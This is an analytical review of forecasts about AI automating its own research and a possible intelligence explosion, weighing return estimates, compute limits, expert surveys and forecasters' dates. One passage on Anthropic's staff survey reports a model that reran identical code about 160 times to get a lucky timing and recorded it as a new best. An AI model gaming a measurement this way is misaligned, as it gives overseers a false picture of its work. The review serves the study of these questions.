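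Chan and colleagues estimate a much stronger acceleration. If r stays at the levels found in past data and no other bottleneck appears, they expect progress to become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation. They start with software efficiency doubling every four and a half months, or slightly more than sixfold growth a year. Their average values imply an r of about 1.4, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so nine doublings take 17 months.

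Their result is close to the worked example with an r of 1.5, but it uses a p of 1.4, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes the standard version of the equation, in which the corresponding number is at most 1 because researchers duplicate work and have to coordinate. With the same r and a p of 0.3, progress would take nearly six years to become ten times as fast.

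However, Chan and colleagues do not include an initial speed-up. If automation immediately made progress eight times as fast, even a p of 0.3 would bring it to ten times its original speed within about two months. Their 1.5-year figure therefore combines an optimistic assumption about adding researchers with a very cautious one about the initial speed-up.

### Where the estimates of r come from

The best data on how quickly discoveries get harder, according to Davidson and Houlden, come from Epoch AI's study of computer vision. There, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They adjusted this figure in five steps:

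| Step | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI more capable, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find easy improvements at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

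The first adjustment shows how much the result depends on judgement. Davidson and Houlden chose to multiply by 2, where small machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. If they had used 1.7, their final median would have been about 1.0, which is the threshold.

Eth and Davidson list central estimates of r in other fields, from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. They put r for AI software at about 1 to 4 while hardware is growing, and at about 0.5 to 2 if hardware stops growing.

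In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates, which Chan and colleagues rely on, range from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The uncertainty is large, and only the 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields start at 0.73 and 0.38.

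Ho and Whitfill don't trust these data much. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature that came from computer vision. They tried a second method, which compares progress in software with the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute. Their estimates of these growth rates give an r of about 0.96. This method leaves out research outside OpenAI, and since academic research has probably grown more slowly, including it would probably raise r.

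Ho and Whitfill's correction for compute has a larger effect. Past software improvements came while compute was growing quickly, so researchers' work may not explain all of them. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input. If compute stops growing, more labour has only a third of the effect, so r must be divided by three, which brings all of their estimates of r below 1.

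Davidson and Houlden make a similar reduction, with two adjustments for fixed hardware that divide r by about 2.4, from 4 to 1.7. But they had already almost tripled Epoch's figure to allow for more capable AI and for improvements after pretraining, and Ho and Whitfill make no such increase. The disagreement about whether r is above 1 is therefore largely about how many extra copies a more capable AI is worth.

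There are good reasons to give capability more weight than it gets in most efficiency data. Chan and colleagues point out that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. Ord argues that models based on efficiency describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, so they may give a lower bound on what AI could achieve if it also became more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill agree that intelligence could be extremely valuable in research, but add that it has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, so measuring progress by intelligence could also lower r.

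Progress could still be fast if r were below 1. Eth and Davidson give an example in which the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. After five doublings, or about ten months, the software would be 32 times as good. They think the best AI systems now improve by roughly that much in a year from better software and more hardware combined.

### Compute for experiments

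Dividing r by three still assumes that enough labour can always make up for a lack of compute. Economists describe how well one input replaces another with a number called ρ (rho). When ρ is 0, their formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function that Greenblatt and Davidson both use, in which extra labour can speed up research without limit. When ρ is negative, the amount of compute limits how fast research can go, however much labour is added.

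According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a ρ of −0.2 implies that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. If labour and compute have equal weight in the formula, the maximum speed-up falls from 32 times at a ρ of −0.2 to 4 times at −0.5 and 2 times at −1. The article quotes Epoch AI's view that nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research.

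These ceilings affect the 60% forecast very differently. At a ρ of −0.2, the 900-fold increase in labour would make software progress about 10 times as fast (ignoring duplicated work), which is close to Davidson and Houlden's median. The ceiling of 32 would stop runaway growth but still allow far more than three years of progress in one year. At a ρ of −0.5, software could never advance more than four times as fast as before. Three years of progress in one year requires six times the earlier pace, so it would be impossible without more chips.

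Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour replaces compute. They fitted two versions of the formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As Chan and colleagues interpret the results, a software intelligence explosion is not possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. Better algorithms would let a company run bigger experiments on the same chips, but would not remove this obstacle by themselves, because they would also raise the scale of the models that those experiments have to inform.

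It is unclear whether experiments have to grow in this way. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. AI researchers could also find bugs before experiments begin and stop experiments once the important results are in. If compute became scarce enough, they could concentrate on improving finished models and the tools around them, which requires fewer large experiments.

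But small experiments can't always replace large ones, as a commenter pointed out in objecting to Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment. Chan and colleagues mention that the transformer brings large gains with a lot of training compute but relatively small gains with little compute. Past estimates of r include such discoveries, which is another reason r could be lower once compute stops growing.

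### Training runs, data and tasks that resist automation

Three years of progress in four months would leave time for only one training run of the usual length. Eth and Davidson reply that companies can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for instance, a run that used to take two months could use ten times as much effective compute and still finish in a third of the time.

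One of Davidson and Houlden's variants accounts for training time. Each time the pace of progress doubles, training has to take half as long, which uses up one doubling of software. This barely changes the results, because software in the model normally needs around five doublings before the pace doubles, and the variant adds only one more.

Ord argues that companies can't shorten training indefinitely. He calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time. If the generation time has a minimum, AI can still improve faster than exponentially, but it can't approach infinite capability by a fixed date, even though simple equations with an r above 1 predict that it will. With a minimum of one month, for example, AI could make larger and larger improvements but no more than twelve a year.

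Davidson and Houlden already limit how far software can improve, so their forecast doesn't require infinite growth. Ord's argument matters more for their fastest runs. Davidson and Houlden measure software by how much research labour it provides, and assume that it has recently doubled every three months. After the median initial speed-up, the first doubling takes only about 11 days, so some of the gains would have to reach the AI researchers without a long training run, for example through better tools or short periods of extra training. There is much more time for new models if three years of progress take one year rather than four months.

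The simulation starts after AI has taken over all of the research, so tasks that AI can't do mainly affect when that starting point arrives. Chan and colleagues cite a July 2026 theoretical study by Davidson and others, which found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome the bottleneck from tasks that people still do. There is no direct evidence yet on which tasks will be automated last or how much they will slow research.

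A shortage of data could slow progress even after full automation. Davidson and Houlden count data as part of software, so they assume that AI researchers will find or produce enough of it. Davidson has acknowledged that not thinking carefully about data is one of the model's biggest weaknesses. Chan and colleagues say that internet data is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028.

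This may affect AI research less than other fields because AI can test a change to its own software and learn from the result. Subjects such as biology may depend on slow experiments in the physical world. If so, the measured gains in software could be large while AI improved much less at other kinds of work. That overall change would be smaller than three years of ordinary AI progress, which improved AI in many fields at once.

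### How the chosen ranges affect the answer

The least certain input is how far software can improve. Like Greenblatt, Davidson and Houlden start by comparing AI training with a human lifetime, which suggests that AI must become about four orders of magnitude more efficient to match human learning. They then list seven ways AI could learn more efficiently than people. Better-organised training material, for example, might improve efficiency by a factor of 3 to 300. The highest values for all seven combine to give 14 orders of magnitude, but they reduced this to 10 because it seemed extremely high and might count some gains twice.

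Lukas Finnveden objected that the range was too narrow. He did not find the higher figure so extreme as a limit on what arbitrarily powerful technology could achieve, noting that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson accepted that a higher limit was reasonable and reran the simulation with 16 orders of magnitude, although this seemed too high to him. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed.

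This is because even the lowest limit in the original ranges allowed six years of progress, so it never prevented a run from reaching three. But 40% of the limits were below ten years, so those runs couldn't reach ten years of progress at any speed. Davidson and Houlden also conclude that AI progress won't be 30 times as fast over a whole year without a major change in how AI works. This follows from their inputs too, since no run allows more than 16 years of progress in total.

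Their estimate of about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump also comes directly from an input rather than from the simulation. They assumed that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6 and spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 58% of it above 1, where progress accelerates.

The simulation helps work out what several uncertain guesses imply together, which is hard to do by intuition. Anyone who disagrees with an input can change it in an online version of the model and see how the result changes. But running the simulation more times would not make the inputs more accurate. The 60% is still an opinion about years of progress, calculated from Davidson and Houlden's opinions about initial speed-ups, diminishing returns and limits.

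They present the rounded results as their predictions, but call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers. They roughly calculate a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the median scenario in the research behind *AI 2027*.

Davidson has also given some of his own views separately from the simulation, mostly in words rather than numbers. He thinks it quite plausible that r is already below 1. Even if r is above 1 when AI takes over research, he sees a good chance that it will fall below 1 before software improves by ten orders of magnitude. He and Eth wrote that a software intelligence explosion was "at least decently likely" if hardware stayed constant, but that they couldn't be confident either way.

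### Whether today's feedback is strong enough

These models mostly describe what would happen after full automation, but a similar calculation can show whether AI is already close to driving its own progress. Tom Cunningham and colleagues published METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* in July 2026. Despite the title, they avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Some people use it for any case in which AI helps to improve AI, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or fully autonomous. They ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI makes progress accelerate without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

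Chan and colleagues, who cite this analysis, write that AI does not yet raise productivity enough to reach that threshold, but that the gains from newer systems are probably getting close. This fits Anthropic's August 2026 assessment that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software intelligence explosion, but it could begin very gradually, so reaching the threshold would not by itself mean years of progress in a few months. As AI takes over more tasks, each software improvement speeds up a larger share of the research, so the feedback gets stronger even if discoveries become harder at the same rate as before.

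Better estimates will need information that outsiders mostly lack. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, so that r can be measured better. Ho and Whitfill propose an experiment that randomly assigns researchers different amounts of compute, a randomised version of one that Greenblatt suggested for Google. They also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, but only a few organisations have enough compute to do this at the frontier.

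## Surveys and structured interviews

Survey organisers choose whom to ask and ask everyone the same question. People who publish their own forecasts choose which event to forecast, and those without strong views mostly publish nothing. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how accurately people predict, asked 18 forecasters how likely the pace of AI progress was to triple before 2029. The median probability was 20% among people with a background in AI or in forecasting it, and 8% among forecasters with excellent general records. Other researchers have interviewed AI scientists or surveyed a large panel about related trends, and Anthropic has asked some of its staff whether a model could replace a junior colleague.

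### The pilot survey on a threefold pace

METR chose eight "experts" for their technical experience in AI or experience forecasting it. One had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a relevant field, and three more had done machine learning research. The other ten participants were superforecasters, who had finished in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament or had been highly accurate on the website Good Judgment Open.

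They all estimated the probability of a threefold pace, with six years' worth of growth in effective compute packed into two years before 2029. They then answered again under several assumptions about what AI would soon be able to do:

| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills | Little change | Little change |
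| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Divided, with some much more sceptical |

METR concludes that seeing whether AI can manage month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. When both groups assume that it can, the gap between their estimates shrinks from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters raise theirs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) obscures this by stating that forecasters' estimates increased to 18% under this assumption. That figure is the superforecasters' alone, and it is lower than the experts' estimate without the assumption.

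The experts' median hardly changes, which is odd, but individual experts may still have changed their minds. The median of eight answers is the average of the middle two, so the three highest could all have doubled without affecting it. An expert who stayed at 20% after learning that AI can do a month of research must either have expected this already or think it matters little. METR warns that some of its summary figures are fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions.

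The end-of-2028 deadline may also have kept the answers low. If 2027 brought only one year's worth of progress at the old pace, 2028 would have to bring five years' worth to reach the required six. An expert could therefore be confident that AI systems capable of research will speed up progress enormously and still doubt that they will arrive in time.

Of all the assumptions, the assumption that the panel agrees is the closest to full automation. Superforecasters who remained sceptical even under that assumption doubted the speed-up itself, not AI's ability to do the research. Participants learned little from RE-Bench because many already expected AI to beat people at it by 2027. One participant noted that companies could train for its small, fixed set of tasks, and another thought it failed to capture novelty and open-ended planning.

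Both groups thought growth in physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate sharply. They thought the part of progress most likely to accelerate was improvements made after a model's initial training. Their probabilities for progress at three times the pace therefore seem to depend more on better software than on companies buying chips faster.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about what would happen to society. METR asked about four extreme outcomes, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year and a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every outcome, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold pace.

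One reason, judging by the written explanations, may be that experts generally took a threefold pace to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split on whether it would mean that. METR had defined the event carefully, but participants still imagined different scenarios. The same problem may affect the 20% and 8% answers, although METR gives less detail about the reasoning behind them.

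### Indirect questions to a larger panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the round held between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The institute designed it to find out whether panellists expected AI to cause an explosion of AI capabilities by improving its own development. However, the main published results concern events that would only be signs of this:

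| Question | Median expert's forecast |
|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 |
| Share of new hires at 15 top technology companies with at most a year's experience | About 7% or 8% through 2040 |
| Value of leading AI companies per employee | $20 million by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million in late 2025 |
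| Three companies with five or fewer full-time employees, each worth at least $10 billion | 5% chance by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2032 |
| Worldwide capacity of the largest data centres | 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024 |

These answers don't suggest that the typical panellist expects AI to replace research staff by 2030. A rise of about 40% in value per employee over five years would be modest for companies whose AI could do all their research. But the answers can't be converted into a probability of automation. Companies might keep their staff after AI could replace them, or their shares might fall for unrelated reasons. A panellist could also give full automation a 30% chance without it affecting her median forecast for any of these questions.

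Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the programming test, the level the median expert had expected for the end of 2030. The institute took this as a sign that the panel was substantially underestimating AI.

A reader commented that the score covered only 15 problems. The four best models at the time of the survey had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2's five correct answers were only two more than their combined total. This makes the jump in ability look smaller, but the question was about the best score by a single model, and the panel's median for that was clearly too low.

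The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* reports on 38 forecasts from an earlier tournament that could be checked by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate, and both groups underestimated AI progress. Forecasts were more accurate in the survey for 2025 that Epoch AI analysed. The median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was almost exactly right, and the forecast for RE-Bench was also close, but the median was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. A panel that is too cautious about benchmarks is not necessarily too cautious about automated research, because progress on benchmarks and progress in automating research can diverge, as Kirgis and colleagues' experiment showed.

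A median also hides how divided the panel is. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the programming problems by 2030. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people. They also found that the vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

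Exact wording matters even in a large survey. Another LEAP question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported that experts gave the slow scenario a 28% chance. A reader objected that panellists had estimated the chance that this scenario would match reality better than the other two. Reality could be closest to the slow scenario and still differ from it in important ways. The institute agreed to correct its report.

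### What AI researchers say in interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and asked for reasons instead of numerical estimates. Seven interviewees worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from other technology firms and non-profit organisations.

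Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, mainly because it would amplify the other risks by speeding everything up. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews contained technical doubts about explosive growth. At least 11 people must therefore have both called the risk severe and expressed such doubts. These views are consistent, since an outcome with a 10% chance can still be among the most serious risks.

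The interviews used broad definitions. Field and colleagues asked about AI that could "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, so that participants would describe the future they expected without being led. Eth and Davidson had used the same term more narrowly, for AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. Claude already meets the broader definition, so expecting such AI did not amount to predicting full automation. The interviews' definition of an intelligence explosion included exponential growth that eventually needs no human help, but did not specify how fast that growth would be.

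Participants mostly agreed on how automation would begin. Seventeen described AI that first becomes very good at programming and then takes on more of the research. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with ideas, and often expected the latter to be harder for AI. Two thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. One PhD student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data.

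One company researcher thought the crucial step was for a model to evaluate its own answers, after which human time would no longer limit progress. For planning, the researcher assumed that METR's time horizon would double every four months, and guessed that 40 hours was five doublings away. Clark's figure for 2026 is about 12 hours, which is fewer than two doublings short of 40.

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome. One professor, though, saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work.

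Part of the difference comes from what the two groups see and hear. Company researchers described regular discussions about self-improving AI, which their leaders encouraged. One said that people at the companies had seen earlier arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false. Another participant said that bringing up self-improving AI in academia could make a person look like "a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that academics treat criticism as a sign of knowledge, and others mentioned the field's history of broken promises.

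Participants at the companies said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them. If believers are more likely to take these jobs, widespread belief among company staff is partly a result of hiring and is weaker evidence of what they have learned there. More sceptical participants added that companies have a reason to exaggerate their abilities to investors. Silence among academics is similarly weak evidence of disbelief if they fear for their reputations. Participants also reported that their colleagues tended to share their views, so the seven company researchers' judgements may not be independent.

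These interviews can't show how common any view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 86% did not take part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who had already thought about the question were therefore much more likely to be included. Before asking whether participants expected an intelligence explosion, the interviewers also asked whether they had read *AI 2027*, and described its scenario to those who hadn't. Participants may then have judged their own expectations against that scenario.

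Turning conversations into counts adds further uncertainty. Field developed the categories alone, and the team used Claude to place participants in them for some of the results. According to the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep advanced research AI increasingly for internal use. In the detailed results, ten of the 20 people who addressed the question clearly expected companies to keep it internal, four expected them to release it, and six thought it would depend. The answer matters for forecasting because outsiders may not be able to tell when AI research has been automated if the systems never leave the companies.

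In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, five researchers imagined that AI had already fully automated their work and discussed what would limit it. These are probably the same five researchers whose guesses about the speed-up Davidson and Houlden used. Some thought AI would gain little by monitoring every experiment, removing subtle bugs and stopping unpromising runs early, while others thought this could help a lot. The researchers expected larger savings on small experiments, where the main constraint is usually the time it takes to write the code. But they were unsure how far small experiments could replace large ones, which is also one of the main uncertainties in the models.

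### What Anthropic's staff report

Company employees can judge AI by how it performs in their own work, although outsiders usually can't check their answers. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it surveyed 18 people about the model's strengths and weaknesses. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of improvements to the software around it.

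Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the participants, as had happened with its previous model, but it did not do so this time. Such discussions can clear up misunderstandings, but they can also bias the result if the company mainly questions people who gave the more alarming answer.

Respondents listed several of the model's weaknesses, including poor research taste, failure to check results, and difficulty managing vague, week-long tasks. In an example from Anthropic's own records, the model finished making a program faster, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded one such result as a new best.

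Anthropic concluded that the survey was consistent with two claims: that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher, and that it would not lead to two years of AI progress in one. Zvi replied in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic should have asked whether the answers ruled out the opposite, and he thought they did not. He is right that being consistent with a claim is a low standard. Still, 17 of the 18 respondents did not think the model was already a replacement, which is some evidence for the first claim. The survey is much weaker evidence for the second, because progress could speed up a lot before AI can replace any particular employee.

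The sample is also very small. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 18 at random, one positive answer would mean that anywhere from under 1% to about 27% of all staff could share that opinion. The company based its decision mainly on its everyday experience with the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones.

The AI Futures Project took the fourfold productivity gain in its August forecast from a separate survey of Anthropic's technical staff, who compared working with the model to working with no AI. The fourfold figure was the geometric mean of their answers, so answers of 1 and 16 would average 4.

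Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that nobody outside the company can tell what "four times" means, because Anthropic published almost nothing about the question or how carefully people answered it. It could mean at least four things:

- AI is as useful as having every employee work four times as fast without it.
- AI is as useful as having four times as many employees without it.
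- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.
- AI did three-quarters of the work.

The first is a much larger gain than the second, because extra people get in each other's way. The third can exaggerate the benefit, since people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, if AI builds a chart that would have taken an engineer four hours, she has not gained four hours of useful work if she would never have spent that time on it.

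Redwood Research estimates the gain in the first sense at about 1.55 times. It calculates that a true fourfold gain would make overall AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. The calculation assumes that research speed rises with labour to the power of 0.55 when compute for experiments is fixed, so four times the labour makes research about 2.15 times as fast. It also assumes that two-thirds of AI progress comes from this research and the rest from larger training runs, which don't speed up.

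Anthropic's own estimate is far more cautious. The company expected that doubling overall progress would take about a 40-fold gain in productivity, roughly ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported. If progress is a simple power of productivity, the exponent must be about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. Redwood Research thinks a gain of about 5.3 times would be enough for a doubling. The two organisations can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same survey answer, and settling what the staff meant would remove only part of the disagreement.

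Redwood Research would like an outside organisation to question employees, managers and leaders. It is most interested in staff who understand the different meanings of productivity and have thought about AI forecasting, even if they are not typical of the company. Their answers would be more precise, but Field and colleagues' interviews suggest that people who choose to think about such forecasts may also be more inclined to believe in rapid progress.

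Surveys outside Anthropic have produced smaller estimates. Respondents to a survey published in May 2026 estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027 (METR, 2026). METR's own staff reported the smallest change of any group, which METR suspects is because they remembered its earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. An early look at what respondents had published also suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

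Such exaggeration can affect forecasts that appear to rest on more objective data. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine whether AI can already sustain its own acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that, for acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reported gains among AI engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, with signs of a recent rise.

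Cunningham and colleagues say both their data and their model are very uncertain. Their result could change a great deal if engineers overstate their productivity gains. A gain of 9% a point compounds to about a fourfold rise over 16 points. If productivity had risen by a factor of only 1.55 over those points, the gain would be less than 3% a point, and self-sustaining acceleration would be much further away.

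Even accurate answers from staff would not show how much faster AI itself is improving. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that companies may need more and more automation just to maintain their current pace, because discoveries get harder. If so, employees could correctly report large and growing benefits from AI for years without progress speeding up. Company records of what AI contributes to each project would be better evidence than surveys, but companies keep most of them private.

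## How far apart the numbers are and how reliable they are

Most median dates for automated AI research fall between 2028 and 2032. The table groups forecasts by step, because two people can give very different figures for different steps without disagreeing.

| Step | Who and when | Event, with its date or condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming automated | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
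| | Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2030 |
| | Lifland, AXRP interview | Automated Coder by the end of 2027 | 20% |
| | Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder by January 2030 / January 2035, without deliberate delays | 60% / 80% |
| AI research automated | Clark, May 2026 | Frontier model able to train its successor by the end of 2027 / 2028 | 30% / 60% |
| | Cotra, 2026 | AI research parity | Median early 2030 |
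| | Greenblatt, March 2026 | AI research parity by the end of 2028 | 30% (median early 2031) |
| | Cotra, early 2026 | Near-full automation by the end of 2026 | 10% |
| | Greenblatt, early 2025 / August 2025 / March 2026 | Full automation by the end of 2028 | 25% / 15% / 26% |
| | Greenblatt, early 2025 / August 2025 | Full automation by the end of 2032 | 50% / 45% |
| | Greenblatt, August 2026 | Full automation | Around 2030 or 2031 |
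| | Greenblatt, late 2025 | Anthropic's "powerful AI" by early 2027 | 6% |
| | METR's simple model, February 2026 | More than 99% automation | Median late 2032 |
| Speed afterwards | Greenblatt, August 2026 | Progress in the first year after full automation | Median 4 or 5 years |
| | Forethought, 2025 | 3+ / 10+ years of progress in one year after full automation, from software alone | 57% / 18% |
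| | Forethought, 2025 | The same amounts in four months | 41% / 12% |
| | Lifland, December 2025 | Superintelligence within one / three years of the Automated Coder | 30% / 60% |
| | Kokotajlo's model settings, April 2026 | Time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence | 1 year |
| | Greenblatt, March 2026 | Time from parity to AI that beats top experts, if parity comes before 2035 | Median 1.75 years |
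| Speed-up by a date | METR pilot, 2025: experts / superforecasters | Threefold pace for two years before 2029 | 20% / 8% |
| | The same | Threefold pace, if AI beats people at month-long research projects | 20.5% / 18% |
| AI beyond the experts | Cotra, early 2026 | Beats the leading expert in every field by the end of 2026 | 5% |
| | Kokotajlo / Lifland, April 2026 | Better than top experts at nearly everything | About 2029 / 2033 |
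| | Greenblatt, August 2026 | Beats people at every job | Median about 2033 |
| | Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 / no AGI by 2050 | 9% / 6% |

### Clark and Greenblatt on the end of 2028

Clark's 60% is 34 points above Greenblatt's 26%. Some of this gap may come from their definitions, depending on what Clark would count as a model that trains its successor. If the model had to work at roughly the pace of a company's own staff, the event Clark describes would be close to full automation. Greenblatt's probabilities for parity and full automation are only four points apart, so about 30 points of real disagreement would remain.

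But if Clark would count a model that took years to build a slightly better one, his event would be closer to adequacy, Cotra's lowest level. She expects AI to reach adequacy within a couple of years, and someone who shared Greenblatt's view of parity could easily give adequacy more than 60%. Clark's essay first describes the event in a fairly weak form, as a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". The different definitions could therefore explain anything from a small part of the gap to all of it.

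The two forecasts are much closer for the end of 2027 than for the end of 2028. *ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers*, an online summary of Greenblatt's March post, lists his probabilities for parity as 7% by the end of 2026, 19% by the end of 2027 and 30% by the end of 2028. The last figure matches the post itself. Clark's probability is 11 points higher for the end of 2027 and 30 points higher for the end of 2028. Most of their disagreement is about what will happen during 2028. If 2027 passes without the event, Clark's figures imply a 43% chance of it in 2028, while Greenblatt's imply 14% (11/81) for parity.

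Clark and Kokotajlo both give early dates. Clark's median falls around September 2028 if he spreads his probability evenly over that year. Kokotajlo's median for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything is about 2029. Such AI could also do AI research, so his median for full automation can't be later than that.

METR's simple model, which has 8 parameters compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, gives the latest date in the group. Even so, in most of its simulations research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035. These forecasters disagree by a few years about when AI will take over research, but they all expect dramatic effects. Others expect a much longer wait. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) mentions a 2023 survey of AI academics with a median of 2047 for AGI, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that it will take several decades.

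### Speed after automation

Greenblatt and Forethought give similar estimates of AI progress in the first year after full automation. Forethought's simulation reaches three years of progress in 57% of runs and ten years in 18%, so its median must be between three and ten years, probably around four. Greenblatt's median is four or five years. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, he compared five years of progress to the jump from GPT-3 to Claude Mythos 5.

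The two forecasts reach similar totals in different ways. Greenblatt expects software to improve about 20 times as fast at first, then slow down a lot within the year. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, it improves 8 times as fast at first and stays at roughly that pace. An experiment that showed a much smaller initial jump would therefore weaken Greenblatt's forecast more than theirs.

### Multiplying the two steps

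Multiplying a probability of automation by a probability of rapid progress afterwards gives a rough idea of how likely both are. For automation by the end of 2028, followed by at least three years of progress in one year, the results are:

- With Greenblatt's probability of automation: 0.26 × 0.57 ≈ 15%
- With Clark's: 0.60 × 0.57 ≈ 34%

Both figures are only illustrations, and none of the forecasters has endorsed either. The second is especially doubtful because Clark's event could happen without the huge, fast AI workforce that Forethought assumes in its 57% estimate.

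Multiplying one person's probability of automation by another's probability that a rapid speed-up would follow can also produce a number that neither would accept. For example, one forecaster might think AI can take over research without having good ideas. She gives automation a 60% chance, but a rapid speed-up afterwards only 30%, because uncreative researchers would soon get stuck. A second forecaster thinks automation requires excellent ideas, so he gives it only 26%, but he gives a speed-up 80% if automation happens. They almost agree on the chance that both happen, at 18% for her and 21% for him. Yet multiplying her first number by his second gives 48%, and multiplying his first by her second gives 8%.

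Forethought's 57% applies whenever automation happens, so anyone who expects earlier automation to bring faster progress, as Greenblatt and Lifland do, would raise the 15%.

The 20% from METR's experts is for a stricter event than the 15%. If AI took over research in December 2028 and the year of rapid progress were 2029, this would count towards the 15% but not the 20%, because the whole two-year period in METR's question has to end before 2029. METR's question may also require five years' worth of progress in 2028 alone.

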